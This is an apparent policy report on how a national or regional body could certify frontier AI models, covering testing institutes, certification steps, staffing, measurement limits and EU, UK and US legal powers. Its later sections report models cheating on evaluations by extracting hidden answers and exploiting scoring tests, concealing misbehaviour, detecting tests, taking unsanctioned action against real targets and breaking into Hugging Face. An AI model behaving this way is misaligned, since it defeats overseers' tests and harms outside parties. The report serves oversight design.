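# What a national or regional body needs before it can certify frontier AI

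## What it means to certify a frontier AI system

Under the proposed certification of frontier AI, a government body would examine an advanced AI model, or the company that develops it, and formally state that it meets a safety standard. The body could later withdraw that statement. Similar arrangements exist for aircraft, medicines and medical devices. So far, public oversight of the most capable AI models has mostly consisted of testing. Government institutes in several countries test new models for dangerous abilities, usually with the developer's consent, and report what they find. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. None of them had certified a frontier model by late 2026.

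### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the boundary moves with every major release. A law needs a criterion that is easier to measure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and as algorithms improve, models trained with less of it can catch up. ARI therefore wants the regulator to revise the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

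The US government already uses a narrow capability test. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber skills to identify a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A very large model with modest hacking skills could count as frontier under ARI's rule but fall outside the order.

The approval of a new airliner shows how evaluation, assurance, certification, licensing and accreditation differ. Before the airliner enters service, the manufacturer flies prototypes, bends the wings until they break and shuts down engines in flight. Each of these tests is an evaluation. Assurance is the larger job of collecting the test results, drawings and production records and judging whether they show that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Certification happens when the aviation authority concludes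 from this evidence that the design meets the rules and issues a type certificate, which it can later suspend or revoke. Licensing is the separate legal rule that keeps aircraft without the required certificates out of passenger service. If the authority leaves part of the checking to outside engineers or laboratories, it first accredits them, meaning that it recognises them as competent.

Aviation law ties the certificate so closely to the permission to fly that the two look like one thing. A government could separate them for AI by certifying the models that pass and leaving the rest on the market, where buyers would draw their own conclusions. The distinction matters in Washington. The June order invites developers to submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release, but, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)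 reports, it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A voluntary certificate would not conflict with that clause. (US bills also speak of "licensed" verifiers. What they license is the auditor, so the right word for it here is accreditation.)

Assurance has a loose and a strict meaning in AI. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* uses the word for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, which could cover a company's report on itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes much stricter audits, in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification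 that would hold up even against deception. It argues that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

Much of an audit would concern the developer's conduct. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists such frameworks among four measures that recur in US state and international rules. ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether the developer follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough by the public standard. A company can pass the compliance check by fully following a weak framework. ARI also wants examiners to look at both the model and the company, since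 testing the model can reveal that it crossed a threshold and nobody acted, while inspecting the company can reveal that nobody ran the tests.

ARI would let accredited private firms take over some compliance work but would never delegate the adequacy judgment, because that judgment helps determine what the next set of public standards will require. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, instead defines an assessment as a review in which a licensed private organisation judges the adequacy of a developer's framework, which gives private organisations at least part of the adequacy judgment.

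### What a certificate asserts, and who relies on it

A careful certificate would name the model version, its safeguards, the date, the standard applied and the body that did the assessment. Each of these can go out of date. A type certificate covers a fixed design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. But AI developers retrain their models, attach new tools and patch safeguards, sometimes because of the testing itself. UK AISI's testers took about six hours to break the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT, then passed the results to the company so that it could repair the safeguards, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. An assurance body would have to decide which changes void its certificate.

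A certificate also could not honestly mean "safe" without qualification. The same report credits UK AISI with finding major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. No model would pass a standard that required safeguards no expert can break. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and that choice is political. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They held that a government answerable to Parliament should make such decisions.

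Certification works for simpler AI products. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 medical devices with AI components that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early 2025, three quarters of them in radiology. The agency can withdraw an authorisation. But most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost notes that some recent frontier models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, a difficulty that does not arise with aircraft.

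Most people who would rely on a certificate, such as buyers, cannot run the tests themselves. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untested models to market drives away customers who want a reliable product, and points to a precedent at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Since 2017, NIST has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and it ranks them by accuracy across sex, age and racial background. Buyers can use these rankings to compare products without a certificate, which suggests that published evaluations alone could provide much of the commercial benefit. Insurers would probably want something firmer. They have little history of losses from which to price frontier AI, and they could require a dated finding that a system meets a known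 standard as a condition of a policy.

Courts might use a certificate as evidence that a developer took reasonable care. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) observes that the voluntary commitments on controls and audits that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could also, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a certificate protected developers from lawsuits, they would value it more, but people harmed by a certified model would be worse off. ARI would not allow any examination result to create immunity or a presumption against liability.

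Other governments would rely on certificates too, because few can examine a frontier model themselves. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test it, so the others had to rely on its findings.

An assurance body can fail these users by passing a dangerous system or by holding up a safe one. Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, so the body needs better evidence to reduce both. The harms are also uneven. A delayed model can still come out next month, but some models cannot reliably be recalled once many people have copied them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence the Commons committee heard on this point. The body therefore has reason to be strictest where release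 is irreversible. Delay still has drawbacks, and President Trump postponed the June order over worries that American companies would lose their lead over China. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for testing.

A delay is hardest to judge when the standard is secret. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it does not specify. ARI is an advocate, and the scheme it describes is voluntary on paper, but the secrecy is real. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had finalised its testing framework in August and had not published it.

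### How governments came to test models

The institutional model is British. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around a summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. They were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, but also included research, standards and cooperation with industry and other governments. Critics already complained that the institutes were too specialised, duplicated the work of existing standards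 bodies and were too close to the companies they tested.

Canada, France and Singapore set up or adapted comparable bodies, with some differences. France, for example, gave more weight to innovation. By May 2026 the New York Times also counted Australia, China and India among the countries with such bodies. The EU AI Office, launched in early 2024, has a safety unit and evaluates models as the institutes do, but it has also been a regulator from the start.

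An early American test shows how an evaluation differs from certification. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November it published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber skills, software development and the strength of the safeguards. Brookings recounts that publicly known tricks got past the safeguards and the model gave answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The finding had no legal consequence, because the institute had no binding standard to judge the model against and no power to act if it failed.

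Both bodies have since changed their names. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and help with voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most proposals still call it CAISI. It remains a testing unit of the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

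| Body, late 2026 | What it may do | Does statute back it? | Does it certify anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Test models that developers agree to share; publish research; advise government | No; the UK has no frontier AI statute | No |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Make voluntary agreements with developers; evaluate models; help to develop voluntary standards | No frontier AI statute; it works through executive policy and agreements | No |
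| EU AI Office | Regulate and evaluate general-purpose models; oversee codes of practice | Yes, the EU AI Act | No frontier model |

Different bodies can do the testing and the certifying. The Commons committee wants UK AISI to keep supplying technical evidence while a separate regulator with statutory powers enforces the requirements. Below, "assurance body" means the public body responsible for the certification decision, whoever runs the tests.

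### The authority above, and the main proposals

Most assurance bodies would answer to a central authority, or at least have to accommodate one. For a state such as California, this is the federal government, and for an EU member country, it is the European Commission. For a national government, it would be an international organisation. One body can be both above and below others, as a federal certifier in Washington would be if it stood above a state regulator in New York and a treaty ever placed it below an international reviewer.

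Political theorists discuss such arrangements in terms of subsidiarity, which Rost defines as the principle that authority should sit at the lowest level at which it works effectively. The principle is hard to apply to frontier AI because a state may be closer to the people affected but unable to test the model. At the international level, no such authority exists. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Britain is offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which spreads the capacity to test models but does not create an international authority.

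Several proposals recur in the debate over how to build an assurance body. ARI wants federal examiners to do the assurance work from the outset, with private verifiers joining only if a sound market for them develops. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, would have CAISI license private organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation in Washington, have also proposed plans for the public oversight of frontier models.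 The proposed International AI Organization would use jurisdictional certification, which means it would certify that a country's oversight is sound and leave the oversight of firms and models to that country.

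## The work behind a certificate, step by step

A frontier model would go through eight steps, six to obtain the certificate and two after it. No government yet runs the whole sequence, but government institutes and private evaluators already do parts of it, and their experience in 2026 suggests where each step fails.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix scope and standard | Application, description of the model, public standard | Agreed versions, uses, risk domains and pass marks | Legal authority; people who can write standards |
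| 2. Obtain access | Scope, and a legal or contractual right | A working copy or connection; documents | Legal power, computing power, secure facilities |
| 3. Test each risk domain | The model and the test suites | Scores with their uncertainty | Testers and computing power |
| 4. Examine the developer's practices | Safety framework, logs, decision records, interviews | Findings on compliance and adequacy | Examiners |
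| 5. Judge the evidence | Test scores, findings, the developer's own case | A reasoned assessment, with its gaps | Senior technical staff |
| 6. Decide | The assessment and the standard | Certificate, conditional certificate or refusal | Independence from the developer |
| 7. Monitor after release | Incident reports, notices of changes, new tests | Confirmation, or a reason to reopen the case | Standing staff and continued access |
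| 8. Suspend or withdraw | Evidence of a breach, a change or a harm | A suspended, amended or withdrawn certificate | Legal power |

### Scope, access and tests

Suppose that a developer asks an assurance body to certify a new model. The two sides first have to agree on what the certificate will cover. The developer may have several versions with different safeguards, and its own engineers may use the model for months before customers do. ARI would cover internal use too, because a model can reach a dangerous capability before the public ever sees it. The body also needs a list of risks. ARI names five domains:

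- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, which includes loss of human control

For each domain, the developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. The framework would also have to specify which results require the developer to act and when the developer must notify the federal government.

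This first step fails when the system being certified is no longer the same as the one that was tested. The Decoder reported that after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version held up. A certificate based on the institute's tests would have described an outdated version of the safeguards.

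Next, the body needs the model itself, preferably also in a form without safeguards, so that testers can tell what it is able to do from what it refuses to do. CAISI reports that developers frequently supply such versions, but they do so voluntarily and can stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A certifier with no right of access would have to stop the certification at this point. Access can also be too limited to be useful. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single rate-limited connection and hit its usage cap before they can run large tests.

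Testers can then either check the developer's results or produce their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls the first option confirmation: assessors repeat some of the developer's tests, review its methods and ask whether its conclusions follow. This saves effort, but assessors who only confirm will miss any danger the developer never thought to test for. Independent tests avoid this problem but cost more to build. The head of EquiStamp, a private evaluation company, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

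Testing a model can itself cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A body that tests dangerous capabilities therefore needs both testers and people who can contain the models they test.

### Compliance and adequacy

While the testers work on the model, examiners look at the company. They have to reach separate findings on compliance and adequacy, and a company can pass one and fail the other. For example, a developer passes on compliance if its framework requires cyber tests before every public release and it has never skipped one. But if its engineers use each model internally for three months before those tests, the framework would probably fail on adequacy, because ARI's minimum standards would also apply to internal use.

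ARI would let private verifiers make only the compliance finding, a technical question that examiners answer by comparing a company's conduct with a fixed, published text. Adequacy findings feed into the next round of federal standards, so a private verifier that made them would in effect help write the rules for the companies that pay it. ARI would therefore keep adequacy findings with the government permanently, even if a good market in private verification develops.

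In practice the line is harder to draw, as a dispute from November 2026 shows. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading, the company already appeared to have crossed it.

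Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold is formally a compliance question, but to answer it an examiner would have to decide how fast "dramatic" is and whether an estimate that might be as low as 1.3 qualifies. That comes close to deciding how strict the framework should be. Examiners would have less discretion if developers expressed thresholds as model behaviour or test results, as ARI demands. A private verifier would need a government ruling on the questions that remained.

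ARI would divide the examination between two kinds of federal staff. Evaluation teams would test models against the public standards and against the developer's own thresholds. A separate oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would inspect safety practices and could discover, for instance, that the developer had skipped a test.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol adds another reason for inspections. In its summary, METR (2026) noted that the model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and the company had shared them. But a later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved or just better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot settle which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's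 internal systems.

### From evidence to a decision, and after it

By the fifth step the body holds test scores, inspection findings and the developer's own argument that the model is acceptably safe. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one such argument, the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR had a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and framing, among other things. (In the later study, staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR counted this as very weak evidence.)

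METR had shown that the case for calling the risk low was weak, but not that the risk was high. An assurance body would meet this situation often and needs a rule for it. If the body can refuse a certificate only when it has proof of danger, a developer gains by supplying poor evidence. ARI puts the burden on the developer by saying that further development or deployment should stop until the parties resolve any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate.

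The judgment also has to convince people who cannot see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence, but readers had to take its judgment on trust. A public body could keep the same evidence secret and still have a second team of cleared experts review all of it before the body decides.

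A certification decision is safest when the person who wrote the standard does not apply it alone. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified cyber standard and determines which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Federation argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evidence and the agencies make the final decision. It admits that the extra assessor would take time and resources, which matters because the scheme gives the government at most 30 days with a model.

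Once the body has issued a certificate, it has to keep checking whether the grounds for it still hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends attaching explicit assumptions to each finding and letting the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. It also recommends periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the parts that change daily. ARI adds mandatory incident reports and protected whistleblowers, either of which could trigger a special examination outside the examiners' own schedule. Monitoring is probably the easiest step to neglect, because the pressure on the body comes mostly from new applicants waiting for an answer.

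Withdrawing a certificate would not necessarily take the model out of use. Where certificates are mandatory, people would have to stop using the model, but in a voluntary scheme the developer would lose only the endorsement. ARI wants a separate emergency power to halt development or recall a model in urgent cases. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A certifier can require less evidence to suspend a certificate. If a developer replaced the safeguards without notice, the certificate would no longer describe the product, and the certifier could suspend it without proving that anyone is in danger.

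### How many testers it takes

If six developers each release four models a year, and each model is tested in five risk domains, the third step requires 120 assessments a year. If each assessment takes four testers four weeks, this step alone requires 1,920 person-weeks, or about 44 full-time testers who each work 44 weeks a year.

Developers will not spread their releases evenly. If three submit a model in the same month, the body needs 60 testers at once, although its average need over the year is about 37. With 44 people, it could make one developer wait, shrink the teams or skip domains. If all six submit together, it needs 120 testers.

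The four-week assumption matches the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Testers have usually had less time, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published figures that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and CAISI had a week. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

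| Illustrative case, four testers per domain | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| Three working days (UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6) | 288 | 7 |
| Three weeks (METR with GPT-5) | 1,440 | 33 |
| Four weeks | 1,920 | 44 |
| Four weeks, ten developers instead of six | 3,200 | 73 |
| Twelve weeks, for an audit that lasts months | 5,760 | 131 |

The short testing windows need fewer staff because the testers do less. Seven people could keep up with six developers if three days were enough, but Apollo's decision suggests that three days is too short for some questions. Team size is the weakest assumption in this estimate, because the published figures give the length of a test but rarely the number of testers.

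*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that its least demanding kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. This allows a rough check on the four-week case, which uses 80 person-weeks per model. At those prices, a tester's working year would cost between $165,000 and $330,000. That range is believable for specialists, which suggests that the four-week case corresponds to a basic audit. The paper's next level takes months, looks at the company as well as the model, and would cost $1 million or more.

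CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations since it began. The comparison with 120 a year is loose, because a single CAISI evaluation may cover several domains, but a certifier would clearly have to work much faster.

None of these cases includes the examination of the developer's practices. METR's study at Anthropic covered one domain and took about 11 weeks. If a team of four did such a study once a year for each of six developers in five domains, the body would need another 30 people, which would bring the four-week case to about 74. The totals still stay in the dozens or low hundreds. ARI expects the volume of examinations, more than any lack of competence, to push the government towards private verifiers.

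### What the tests can measure

A second problem is that the measurements have become unreliable, which more testers would not fix. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the scoring tests.

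The result depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust.

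A test can reasonably count cheating as failure or as success, depending on what it is meant to measure. Somebody who wants to know whether the model can do honest engineering work should count it as failure, while a security official might count it as success, because finding a way around a computer system's rules is the skill that worries him. A standard would have to specify what the tests measure before they begin, or the developer and the certification body will argue about it afterwards.

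METR still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a certifier that reasoned the same way would be relying on the applicant's figures after its own test had failed.

Time horizons are uncertain even for models that do not cheat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, so the general trend looks solid. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less to forecasters, who care about the slope, than to a certifier,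 who has to rule on one model. A model measured at 10 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, so a certifier could not be sure that it fell below a 16-hour threshold.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rule that reopened a certificate after every tenfold gain would treat the two as equal.

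Critics also dispute whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. If he is right, a strict threshold would delay models that pose little danger. If models hide their abilities during tests, the threshold would instead let dangerous ones through. A former METR researcher told Axios that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

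METR has tried to widen its tests by including tasks that depend on judgment in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Such tasks may be closer to real research, but people have to grade them, which would add to the workload.

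A certifier cannot wait for perfect measurements, so it needs a rule for handling uncertainty. It could compare the threshold with the unfavourable end of the interval instead of the best estimate. On METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol has an estimate of 11.3 hours and an upper bound of 40, so it would pass a 30-hour limit on the estimate but fail on the upper bound. This rule would also give developers a reason to support better measurement, since a narrower interval would help a safe model pass.

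### Certifying the process or the model

Another response is to certify something easier to observe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that a standards body certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of snapshots, meaning one model's result on one benchmark at one time. Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. The three argue that frontier assessment has no settled science, that benchmarks saturate, and that models change between measurements. They think early evaluations should openly claim only provisional confidence.

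The proposal matches the stages at which danger now arises. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in a post cited by Axios that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. A certificate based on a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent that harm. UK AISI has moved in the same direction with technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation cycle, as *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October. Process evidence is also easier to verify, because examiners can establish from logs and interviews whether a developer ran a test, who saw the result and whether the release went ahead anyway.

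But a company can follow a sound process and still produce an unsafe model. Most safety processes depend on the very measurements that are in doubt. A developer may sincerely promise to stop at a horizon of 40 hours, but the promise gives little protection if the measured horizon can be 11 hours or 270. Examiners can also approve the practices they looked at and miss the one that fails. In late June METR described OpenAI's monitoring and its openness about incidents as reassuring. The following month, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had not vouched for the isolation of OpenAI's test systems, so the breach does not refute its assessment, but it would have discredited a general certificate for OpenAI's safety process.

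As a partial answer, Nguyen and colleagues would have institutions independent of the industry keep evaluating models. This continuous monitoring should reveal some of the dangerous models that a good process lets through. That works when the developer still controls the model and can change it or switch it off. If anyone can download the model, monitoring may reveal the danger too late to act on it.

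Aviation authorities approve a manufacturer's production system and also certify each aircraft design. An AI certifier could likewise certify a developer's process for a limited period and issue a dated finding for each model, stating the tests, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the finding lapses. With the tools available in late 2026, it could certify the process with more confidence than it could issue findings on models. An irreversible release would still need a finding on the model, and the certifier should refuse certification if the evidence is too weak to support one.

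## Legal powers

A developer that fails to get a certificate can still release its model unless another rule forbids it, so the effect of a refusal depends on the legal powers that back it. These range from reading what a company chooses to send to switching off a product that millions of people use. A government can grant the weaker powers without granting the stronger ones.

### Nine powers

| Power | Does a voluntary certifier need it? | Does a licensing authority need it? |
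|---|---|---|
| Receive information | Yes | Yes |
| Compel information | No; it can refuse applicants that withhold it | Yes |
| Compel access for testing | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Set binding standards | Only for holders of its certificate | Yes, for every developer in scope |
| Require fixes | Only as a condition of the certificate | Yes |
| Refuse or withdraw a certificate | Yes | Yes, and the permission goes with it |
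| Restrict the market | No | Yes |
| Fine | No | Yes, in practice |
| Issue emergency orders | No | Not strictly, but it would want them |

A voluntary certifier must be able to receive confidential information, set the standard for its own certificate, and refuse or withdraw that certificate. It does not need the power to compel cooperation, because applicants want the certificate. If a developer refuses to provide the logs of a safety test, the certifier closes the application without either side going to court.

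Voluntary certification does not cover developers that do not want a certificate, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to apply. Powers to compel information and access would let the government find out what these developers' models can do without delaying any release. These powers would be worth having even in a country that never intends to license AI.

A licensing authority can keep a model off the market, but it also needs milder penalties. If its only sanction is to withdraw a popular model, it will rarely punish a developer for filing an incident report a week late, and developers know that. Fines make smaller breaches worth pursuing. Emergency orders should be treated separately from licensing, because a government may have to stop a dangerous model that nobody certified or licensed.

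In late 2026, the EU had nearly all of these powers but no certificate to issue. The US government had used one of the strongest powers, but its testing body had hardly any.

### The EU's powers, article by article

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. All developers in scope must keep technical documentation. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Four articles of the Act give the Commission its enforcement powers.

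Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each demand and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can ask the Commission to send a request.

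Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after the scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can require a developer to submit to evaluation or provide this access.

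Under Article 93 the Commission may ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it can ask for a market restriction whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

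The Act calls these measures requests, but Article 101 makes them compulsory in practice. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores an information request, refuses access for testing or disregards a measure. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers have a right to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

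The Commission began with the mildest of these powers, sending information requests in late August 2026. Under the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after the information it has requested proves insufficient. The Commission is not accusing the recipients of anything by sending a request, but the replies will show whether the office can get candid answers from companies that have so far mostly set the terms of their dealings with governments. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the office cannot yet enforce the rules for those models.

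The four articles do not let the Commission declare that a model has passed. Developers need no approval before release, and a buyer cannot infer from the Commission's silence that it examined a model and found it acceptable. To certify models, the EU would need a public standard with pass marks and a formal decision on each applicant. It can already make developers cooperate, a power the other two bodies would have to get from their legislatures.

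### The British and American institutes

UK AISI is part of a government department. No Act of Parliament gives it duties or powers, and it tests models under agreements that developers can stop honouring. When OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly decided in September 2026 to keep new models from it, the institute had no legal power to require access.

CAISI's legal position is hardly better. It also nominally coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, but no statute assigns it that or any other task. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

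UK AISI has more influence than CAISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also shares its results with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A body can therefore achieve a lot through skill and good relations alone, but a certifier could not depend on them because it would sometimes have to refuse to certify the companies whose goodwill it needs.

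Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did little to strengthen CAISI's standing. It never mentions CAISI and assigns the design of a voluntary testing framework to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The government's window of up to 30 days runs before a developer shares its model with "other trusted partners", so it can close well before the public release.

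The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways a voluntary review scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the secret criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. If Congress made participation mandatory, that would address only the first problem, because the criteria could still be too narrow or the review too short.

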